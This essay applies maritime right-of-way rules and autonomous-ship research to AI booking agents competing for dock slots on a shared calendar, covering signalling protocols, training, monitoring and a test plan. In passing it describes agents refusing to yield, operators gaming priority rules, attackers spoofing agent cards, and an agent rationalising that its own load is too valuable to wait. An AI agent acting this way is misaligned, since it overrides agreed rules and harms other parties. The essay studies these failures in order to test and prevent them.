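A case from 2006 is more useful for a designer. One ship arranged by radio to pass another starboard to starboard, but the person who answered was on a third, unidentified vessel. The agreement also required a turn that the COLREGs didn't allow. The agency concluded that if the agreed turn had followed the rules, the ships would have passed clear despite the mistaken identity. A default rule can therefore protect the parties even when they miscommunicate, as long as they don't agree to depart from it.

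Negotiating manoeuvres by radio is dangerous even when ships can identify each other by AIS, and the agency still discourages it. In 2014 a bulk carrier and a container ship collided in open sea, with hardly any traffic around them, after their officers relied on the radio to negotiate a manoeuvre contrary to the COLREGs. Transport Malta's *The Use of VHF Radio Communication and AIS for Collision Avoidance* adds that a private agreement can endanger nearby vessels that are following the rules, and that talking uses up time the ships need for manoeuvring.

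This evidence comes from collisions, so it can't show how often radio agreements succeed. *A collaborative collision avoidance strategy for autonomous ships under mixed scenarios* notes that officers usually confirm their intentions by radio, and that having nobody on the bridge makes coordination harder for autonomous ships. The sensible compromise is to let agents use signals to confirm what the rule already requires. If two agents want to swap roles, both should have to accept in a fixed format, and the platform should check that the swap doesn't affect a third agent. If either step fails, the ordinary roles apply.

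### What current agent protocols provide

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol that lets agents built by different companies exchange work. According to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), Google published it in April 2025, and more than 150 organisations support it. The version 1.0 specification froze in March 2026. Microsoft (2026) describes that version as the first stable one, ready for production use.

Under A2A, each agent publishes an agent card, a file that describes what it can do, where to reach it and how to log in. When one agent gives another a task, the task is always in one of nine states:

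- **Active:** submitted or working.
- **Interrupted:** waiting for input or for authorisation.
- **Finished:** completed, failed, cancelled or rejected.
- **Unspecified:** a technical default.

None of these states expresses priority, yielding or doubt about another agent's intentions. A2A doesn't need them for delegation, which is its purpose, but the protocol would not have prevented the dock-slot loss. Agent A and Agent B never gave each other work and interacted only through the calendar. A2A allows extensions, so developers could add the four signals without starting a new protocol, and an agent could declare on its card that it supports them.

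The protocol goes further on identity by letting an agent sign its card, so that others can detect changes. Ghumare warns about "shadowing", in which an attacker copies a trusted card but changes the address where others send work. A valid signature shows that the card is intact, but the recipient still has to decide whether to trust the organisation that signed it. There is no standard registry to consult.

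The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on the wider problem. In a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how an agent might convey the intent of its actions and how to make sure its logs are tamper-proof. A designer of yielding signals has to answer nearly the same questions. But the proposed project would begin with agents inside a single organisation and leave out external agents from untrusted sources, which are the ones most likely to need rules of the road. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses and that NIST scheduled a session on its next steps for November 2026.

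A shared platform doesn't have to wait for a universal scheme. To follow the calendar's rule, Agent B needs only confirmation that the calendar has authenticated both requests and put them in order, not the identity of Agent A's operator. The platform should hold each operator's name and contact details and release them after a loss.

### Can other agents exploit the rules?

In the coordination game, other agents would learn to hold every time against an agent that always yields, so it would lose 1 per encounter instead of an average of 0.5 under fixed roles. If two agents that always yield met, each would lose 2. Developers should therefore train agents to follow their role, which means holding half the time.

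The harder case is an agent that refuses to yield when it should. The stand-on agent can't sensibly punish it on the spot, because it would lose 10 by holding to the end and only 1 by giving way, so the penalty has to come later. One option is to give the offender the lowest priority in its next three encounters. It would then yield in all three instead of about half of them, losing an extra 1.5, which is more than the 1 it saved by refusing. This works if the platform catches more than two in three refusals and can make the offender wait. The penalty should apply to the operator's account, since otherwise the operator could avoid it by registering a new agent.

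Operators can also game the priority rule. If priority depends on arrival time, an operator can request ten slots early and cancel nine later. A small deposit, returned only if the agent uses the slot or releases it in good time, would discourage this. A limit on open requests would also help, but only if it applies per operator rather than per agent, because one company can run hundreds of agents.

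Keeping the original timestamp creates another loophole, because an agent could leave an old task running for weeks and attach each new booking to it. The timestamp should therefore apply to only one delivery and expire when that delivery is complete or the operator replaces it with another.

### Encounters among many agents

Agents, like ships, can face contradictory duties when a third party arrives. *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* proposes that regulators rank the aims of the law, with avoiding a collision at the top, though they may leave some aims unranked. Each ship can add its own preferences, such as saving fuel, without disclosing them. The paper proves that these preferences can rule out some legally acceptable outcomes but never create unlawful ones. In seven simulated encounters with up to four vessels, the method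 could show that every rule broken in the ships' final plans was impossible to keep or conflicted with another legal requirement that was at least as important or unranked against it. In every case tested, it also identified ships that departed from the plan, using only public information. Seven encounters is a small test, but an adjudicator would find this kind of explanation for broken rules very useful.

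A calendar could use a similar ranking, in which each agent first protects the shared record, then yields where required, then holds, and only then pursues its own task. Suppose Agent C asked for the slot first, Agent B second and Agent A third. Agent B has to yield to Agent C but hold against Agent A. Because yielding ranks higher, Agent B moves and signals the change so Agent A can plan around it.

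Conflicts between two parties will probably remain the most common kind. *Two Phase Locking* reports that in typical database applications, more than 90% of deadlocks involve only two tasks. Conflicts between agents may involve more parties, because agents often hold resources much longer than database tasks do, which gives others time to join the queue.

Moving one agent can also displace others. If Agent B has priority over the agent that booked the next slot, the other agent has to move too, and may displace a third. When priority depends on age, each displaced agent is younger than the one that displaced it, so the chain must end. Even so, a dispute over one slot could disrupt a whole afternoon of deliveries. The platform should therefore let an agent displace a booking only if nobody has acted on it yet, and otherwise send the agent to the next free slot.

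## Training and testing agents to yield and signal

Rules of the road protect a calendar only if the agents using it follow them. A developer has to put each rule in a form that software can check, train the agent on it, search for encounters in which the agent still breaks it, and monitor the agent once it is in use. Researchers have taken these steps furthest for autonomous ships, mostly in simulation. Applying their methods to booking agents is again reasoning by analogy.

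### Writing a rule that software can check

The COLREGs require a give-way ship to act early and substantially, which no program can test without numbers. Krasowski and Althoff (2024), in *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, supplied the numbers and wrote the rules in temporal logic, a notation for what must happen and when. In this notation, **G** means "always", **F** means "at some point within the stated time" and **U** means "until". With their figures filled in, in seconds, the crossing rule is roughly

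$$\mathbf{G}\big(\text{crossing} \Rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{[0,130]}\,\text{turn} \wedge \mathbf{F}_{[60,200]}\,\text{clear}\big).$$

Whenever the ship has to give way in a crossing encounter that will last at least a minute, the rule requires it to turn at least 20 degrees to starboard within 130 seconds. The two ships must also no longer be on course to collide at some point between 60 and 200 seconds.

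A second formula forbids a stand-on ship from turning while it has that role. A third covers emergencies. The software works out every position the other ship could reach in the next three minutes. If any of them lies on its own ship's path, it starts an emergency manoeuvre and continues until the danger is over. The emergency rule has the highest priority and the stand-on rule the lowest.

These formulas are narrower than the law. They leave out the middle stage of Rule 17, in which a stand-on ship may act early, so the ship must keep its course and speed until there is an emergency. They count only a turn as giving way, so ship A in the earlier crossing example would fail for slowing down, although the COLREGs allow it. They don't cover whistle signals. An agent learns the formula, not the law, so a developer should compare the two line by line before training starts.

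For the warehouse calendar, a first attempt might be

$$\mathbf{G}\big(\text{conflict} \wedge \text{later request} \Rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{[0,60]}\,\text{withdrawn}\big).$$

An agent that withdraws its request after 20 seconds and resubmits it after 25 still satisfies this formula. Replacing the last part with $\mathbf{F}_{[0,60]}(\text{withdrawn}\ \mathbf{U}\ \text{closed})$ fixes this, because the request must then stay withdrawn until the calendar closes the conflict. A signal needs its own rule. For example, once an agent has acknowledged a conflict as the give-way party, it must not write to that slot until the conflict is closed.

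### Training with the rule

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions in a simulator, receives points for the results and gradually shifts towards actions that earn more. A developer can apply a formal rule either by deducting points when the agent breaks it or by action masking, which lets the agent choose only among actions that comply with the rule.

Krasowski and Althoff compared the two on simulated encounters between a 175-metre container ship and one other vessel. They trained ten copies of each kind of agent and tested them on encounters not used in training.

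| Training | Masking in the test | Reached the goal | Collided | Violations per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule penalty | No | 86.8% | 3.13% | 2.65 |
| Rule penalty | No | 90.7% | 2.85% | 2.24 |
| No rule penalty | Yes | 44.0% | 0% | 0 |
| Rule penalty | Yes | 47.6% | 0% | 0 |
| Rule penalty and masking | Yes | 86.3% | 0% | 0 |

The penalty alone helped surprisingly little. Masking stopped the violations, but adding it only after training roughly halved how often the ship reached its goal, probably because the mask led the agents into situations they had rarely met before. The drop was much smaller, from about 84% to 80%, in 49 less demanding encounters taken from real traffic records.

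The collision column shows that no collisions were observed, but this doesn't guarantee that none will occur. The COLREGs don't define which manoeuvre best avoids a collision in an emergency, so nobody can prove that a ship has chosen it.

Gonzalez, Paine and colleagues (2026) make a case for adding the rules after training in *Multi-Objective Compliance-Integrated Coevolution*. Their small uncrewed boats learned in simulation to rescue swimmers as a team, and the researchers added the COLREGs later as a separate set of preferences. Each boat then chose the course and speed with the best weighted total of preferences. The operator can change the weights without retraining the boats, which is useful if a boat may have to break a right-of-way rule to reach someone who is drowning. Up to eight boats worked together on a river without colliding.

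If an agent adds up weighted scores for its mission and the rules, a strong enough preference for the mission can outweigh the rules. The river boats therefore had a separate safety filter that could override the controls to keep them 13 metres apart. A booking agent does no emergency rescues and its priorities rarely change, so its developer should train it with the restrictions already in place.

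### Searching for failures

Dangerous encounters are rare in ordinary traffic, so an agent gets little practice with them. Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2025) generated them deliberately in *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*. They used falsification, which means searching for a situation in which a system breaks its specification.

The search relies on a measure of how close the agent came to breaking the rule, so the researchers gave each part of the rule a margin in seconds. If a ship has to turn 20 degrees but turns only 14, it is 6 degrees short. At its maximum turning rate of about 0.86 degrees a second, that is a margin of −7 seconds. When a rule has two parts that must both hold, its margin is the smaller of the two.

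An optimisation program then adjusts the other ship's movements, first to create an encounter and then to push the margin below zero. The other ship must also obey the rules, so any violation is the trained agent's. The program adds the encounters it finds to a pool of 1,024 on which the agent trains, replacing the oldest as the agent improves.

The researchers compared three versions of this method with a baseline trained on random encounters. They had tuned the baseline's settings over 90 runs to make it as strong as possible.

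| Test | Measure | Baseline | Falsification-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scenarios | A give-way rule applied | 21% | 33–38% |
| Random scenarios | Followed it when it applied | 78% | 89–90% |
| Random scenarios | Reached the goal | 75% | 44–47% |
| Adversarial scenarios | A give-way rule applied | 66% | 47–50% |
| Adversarial scenarios | Followed it when it applied | 36% | 72–73% |

Counting runs in which no give-way rule applied as successes raises the baseline's compliance on random scenarios from 78% to 96%, almost the same as the others'. A developer could truthfully advertise the 96% while hiding a serious weakness. Compliance figures should therefore cover only encounters in which the agent had a duty.

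The adversarial scenarios came from the pools used to train the falsification-trained agents, which gave those agents an advantage. Even so, the agents broke the rule in more than a quarter of the encounters where it applied. The study's results don't include a collision rate, so the best collision figures for this line of work are still those from 2024. The study also tested the agents only in the give-way role, so it doesn't show whether they would hold their course when they should.

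Goal-reaching fell from 75% to about 45% as the ships' behaviour improved, a large drop that may be partly due to a tight deadline. Each run lasted 20 minutes and the goal was about 10 kilometres away. At 10 metres a second, the top of the preferred speed range, a ship covers 12 kilometres in that time, so one large detour could make it late.

### Why the penalty shouldn't copy the liability share

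An agent trained to minimise its operator's own bill can reject a manoeuvre that would save the two operators money overall. Suppose a give-way agent isn't yielding, and there is a 10% chance that the conflict will cost the two operators a total of $1.2 million. The stand-on agent can remove the danger with a manoeuvre that costs its operator $50,000, which is less than the expected joint loss of $120,000. But its operator would bear only 30% of that loss, or $36,000, so an agent trained on the operator's bill would not make the manoeuvre.

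| Penalty used in training | Expected penalty for holding on | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|
| Its operator's own damage, $300,000 | $30,000 | Hold on |
| Its operator's 30% share of the joint loss | $36,000 | Hold on |
| The whole joint loss | $120,000 | Make the manoeuvre |

An agent trained to minimise only its operator's 30% share of the loss won't spend $50,000 to prevent an expected joint loss of $120,000, because doing so saves its operator only $36,000 on average. Rules 2 and 17 forbid that behaviour at sea. It would also fail Hand's test, since the precaution costs less than the expected joint loss, so the agent would learn to commit the breach that made its operator liable.

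Each agent should therefore train on the whole joint loss. This is Shavell's proposal without its main drawbacks, because a simulator has no victims to compensate and records every accident. Gonzalez and colleagues used a related method for their rescue boats. Each boat's score was the number of swimmers the team would have failed to rescue without it, regardless of how anyone might later divide the credit.

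Training needs to penalise the give-way agent for failing to give way, even when no damage results. If it penalises only losses, and the stand-on agent always steps in to prevent them, the give-way agent learns that it can barge through.

The size of the penalties matters too. In the 2024 ship experiments, a ship gained 50 points for reaching its goal and lost 50 for a collision. If a collision also meant missing the goal, a 3% collision risk lowered the expected score by only about 3 points, which a slightly better chance of arriving could outweigh. A ship lost 40 points for stopping, almost as many as for colliding. That discourages a ship from giving up, but it would be a bad penalty for a booking agent, whose safest response to confusion is often to stop.

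### Ranking rules instead of weighting them

Penalties allow safety to be traded for progress. *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* instead ranks legal aims so that no amount of time saved can make up for a worse legal result. It does not rank the give-way and stand-on duties against each other.

In one test, three ships converged so that each had to give way to one ship and hold its course for another, which is called standing on. All three turned to starboard, which broke their stand-on duties. The software checked every alternative open to each ship, out of 41 possible tracks. Only two alternatives would have satisfied a ship's stand-on duty, and both would have made its failure to give way worse, so the violations were unavoidable under the ranking.

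In the same test, there were at first 102 combinations of tracks in which no ship could improve its legal position by changing course alone. When each ship also preferred to arrive quickly, 17 of those remained and no new ones appeared. A regulator can also narrow the choice by adding a rule. In a version with a fishing vessel, adding Rule 18's ranking of vessels cut the legal combinations from 92 to 50. In all 42 that disappeared, a power-driven ship had failed to give way to the fishing vessel.

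To test whether an auditor could catch a rule-breaker, the researchers made one ship ignore the law and head straight for its goal at full speed. The check flagged the ship in three of four cases. In the fourth, the ship was the stand-on party towards both others, so the law required it to go straight. A platform could run a similar check on its logs to see whether an agent had a better legal option, given what the others did.

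The method is harder to use while agents are working. The ships have to exchange proposals and each commit to a complete track before the encounter begins. In the three-ship test, the version that always finds the best lawful plan needed 159 messages. A quicker version needed about 11, but it sometimes produces a worse plan. Agents that change plans every few seconds would have to repeat the process each time.

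### Monitoring agents in use

Testing can't cover everything, so an agent also needs a monitor that recognises an encounter as it develops. A simple monitor predicts one future track for the other ship and checks it against the rules. If waves push the other ship off that track, the warning may come too late.

In *Staying on Spec*, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) predicted a region of possible positions and speeds for a vessel instead of a single track. They ran a model vessel across a laboratory pool about 100 times to measure how far its motion departed from their equations, and fed the extremes into a simulator. From 1,500 simulated runs they drew regions that should contain at least 95% of the vessel's possible tracks, and checked them against 1,500 more. During a trial, the agent took evasive action as soon as any point in the region would create a lasting encounter.

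They tested the monitor with a one-metre model tugboat and a 2.6-metre drillship. These are the results for head-on encounters in waves:

| Monitor | Encounters | Detected | Ended in collision | Average time to evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to closest approach | 10 | 90% | 10% | 2.95 s |
| Single predicted track | 8 | 75% | 38% | 8.64 s |
| Predicted region | 8 | 100% | 0% | 5.54 s |

The monitor based on time to closest approach was the fastest on average, but it reacted too soon in some trials and too late in others. The region-based monitor detected all 40 encounters across all conditions, with no collisions. That is encouraging, but with only 40 trials, the true collision rate could still be as high as about 7% at 95% confidence. The detection rate also doesn't count needless evasions, which matter on a busy calendar.

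A calendar monitor could use a range in the same way. Suppose the platform's records show that agents take between 5 and 50 seconds to withdraw after they acknowledge a conflict. If an agent hasn't acknowledged the conflict 15 seconds after the notice, its withdrawal could come after the 60-second limit. A monitor that used the average would still predict a withdrawal in time. Signalling doubt early does little harm, so the monitor that uses the range is better for triggering that signal. Giving up the slot is a greater loss and should require stronger evidence.

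### How the failures show up in tests

A developer who looks only at averages can easily miss late yielding. An agent that withdraws after 20 seconds in 99 conflicts and after 400 seconds in one averages under 24 seconds. The test report should give the slowest cases and the number that exceeded the time limit.

An agent that yields too often leaves work unfinished. The planner in *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* rules out every velocity that could lead to a collision or break a steering rule, then picks the remaining one closest to the ship's intended velocity. If none remains, the ship stops. Uncertainty about the other ship's position or speed rules out more velocities, so a ship with poor sensors will give way more often. A developer can detect excessive yielding in a booking agent by making it the stand-on party against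 a partner that yields properly and counting how often it still gives up its slot.

To find misleading signals, the tester compares each signal with what the agent does next. An agent may announce that it is withdrawing and then write to the slot again. It may also withdraw without saying so, which leaves the other agent to guess. The tester needs to count these two errors separately, because an agent that never signals can't send a false signal.

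If both agents yield by moving to the next free slot, the first clash disappears from the log, but they clash again in the new slot. A test that ends at the first withdrawal would record a success. The tester should let the encounter run until both agents have a slot or have stopped, and should use partners that also move, because the problem can't occur with a partner scripted to always hold its slot.

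The hardest failure to notice is a private convention. In self-play, an agent trains against copies of itself, and the copies may settle on a signal that no outsider knows. Suppose one developer's agents learn that the lower order number yields, and another's learn that the higher one does. Each group works perfectly on its own. When the two meet, the encounter always goes wrong:

| Lower order number belongs to | First developer's agent | Second developer's agent | Result |
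|---|---|---|---|
| First developer's agent | Yields | Yields | The slot stays empty |
| Second developer's agent | Holds | Holds | The calendar is at risk |

With the losses from the earlier coordination game, these pairs lose an average of 6 per encounter, compared with 0.5 for pairs that share a rule. A developer can look for such conventions by training several copies separately and then pairing them. A large drop in performance means each copy has learned a private convention. Shuffling order numbers and other irrelevant details in every training run makes it harder for a convention to depend on them. The calendar's official order of requests should stay visible and accurate, so that it is the only reliable guide.

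### What carries over to language-model agents

Rule compliance is easier to check in booking agents than in ships. The calendar records requests and withdrawals exactly, so nobody has to estimate angles or allow for waves. Action masking also works for booking agents, because software around the model can block a forbidden write before it reaches the calendar.

The ship results suggest that agents should be trained with the block in place. An agent that has never had a request refused may treat its first refusal as a temporary error and keep trying, as Agent B did. It needs practice in responding to refusals, such as by choosing another slot or calling a person.

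The search for failures has to cover more for a language-model agent than for a ship, because a ship has only a few controls, while the agent can read any message and write almost anything in reply. The search program could vary the wording, order and timing of messages, and include claims that a load is urgent or that the conflict is already over. As in the ship study, the partner should follow the rules in some tests, so that any failure is clearly the agent's. Other tests should use partners that break the rules.

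Developers can train an agent by showing it many conflicts and the right response to each, or by explaining why the two agents need different roles and why the later one yields. The ship baseline shows the limits of training on examples, since its compliance fell from 78% to 36% when the encounters became less familiar. Explanations may help an agent handle a message that no example covered, but the agent may also use them to excuse not yielding. For example, it might decide that the rule exists to prevent waste and that its own load is too valuable to wait.

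The sensible course is to use both and then test whether the agent understands the rule. One way to do this is to reverse the rule on a test calendar, so that the earlier request yields. An agent that has only memorised "later yields" will get this wrong. Another test is to keep the rule and give the agent a persuasive reason to ignore it.

In experiments published in 2025, Elif Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4, now an old model, was poor at a repeated game in which two players do best by taking turns. It did better when they asked it to predict the other player's move before choosing its own. A booking agent could make a similar prediction before it acts on a conflict notice. Also in 2025, Ariel Flint Ashery and colleagues showed that groups of language models can settle on a shared name without central instruction, and that a small minority that keeps using a different name can change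 the group's choice. Agents on a calendar might also gradually adopt a custom that conflicts with the written rule, especially if one large operator's agents never yield.

Training to yield also does nothing for an agent that doesn't know another agent is there, so conflict notices need tests of their own.

### A test plan for the dock-slot agents

Both agents should pass every test in both roles, because next time Agent B may be the one that asks later. The limits come from the timetable proposed for the calendar, and the other numbers are suggestions.

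| Test | Set-up | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Giving way | 3,000 conflicts with a partner that holds | Every request withdrawn within 60 seconds and not resubmitted before the conflict closes |
| Standing on | 3,000 conflicts with a partner that yields on time | Slot kept in at least 99%, with no resubmissions |
| Partner fails to yield | 3,000 conflicts with a partner that sends no acknowledgement and never withdraws | Doubt signal within 35 seconds; writing stopped and a person called by 60 seconds, every time |
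| Honest signals | All signals from the tests above | No write to a slot after announcing a withdrawal |
| Unfamiliar partners | 300 conflicts with each of ten agents not used in training | No missed limits, and completed bookings within two percentage points of the result with copies |
| Search for failures | A program varies messages, delays and the order of requests | No new breach in 3,000 fresh attempts after the last correction |
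| Lost tools or missing notices | 300 runs of each fault | The agent or its fixed fallback stops all writing within 60 seconds |
| Useful work | A simulated week of normal bookings | At least 95% of the bookings made by a simple program that follows the rules perfectly |

As with the inevitable-accident defence, 3,000 clean trials put the failure rate below about 0.1% at 95% confidence. The 300 runs with each unfamiliar partner can only rule out rates above about 1%, but that is enough to expose a private convention, which would fail far more often. Running 3,000 one-minute conflicts one after another would take 50 hours, but running them on 100 copies of the calendar at once takes half an hour.

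The tester should also rerun the original dispute. If the old Agent A meets a corrected Agent B, the calendar will still be corrupted in about 10 of 100 runs, as it was in the expert's replays. That shouldn't count against Agent B if it signalled and stopped on time, because no stand-on agent can guarantee the result alone. If both agents have been corrected, a single corrupted calendar should fail the pair.

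A pass applies only to the version tested. The developer should repeat the whole plan whenever the model, its instructions or the calendar's rules change, and should include some new partners each time so that the agent can't just learn the test.
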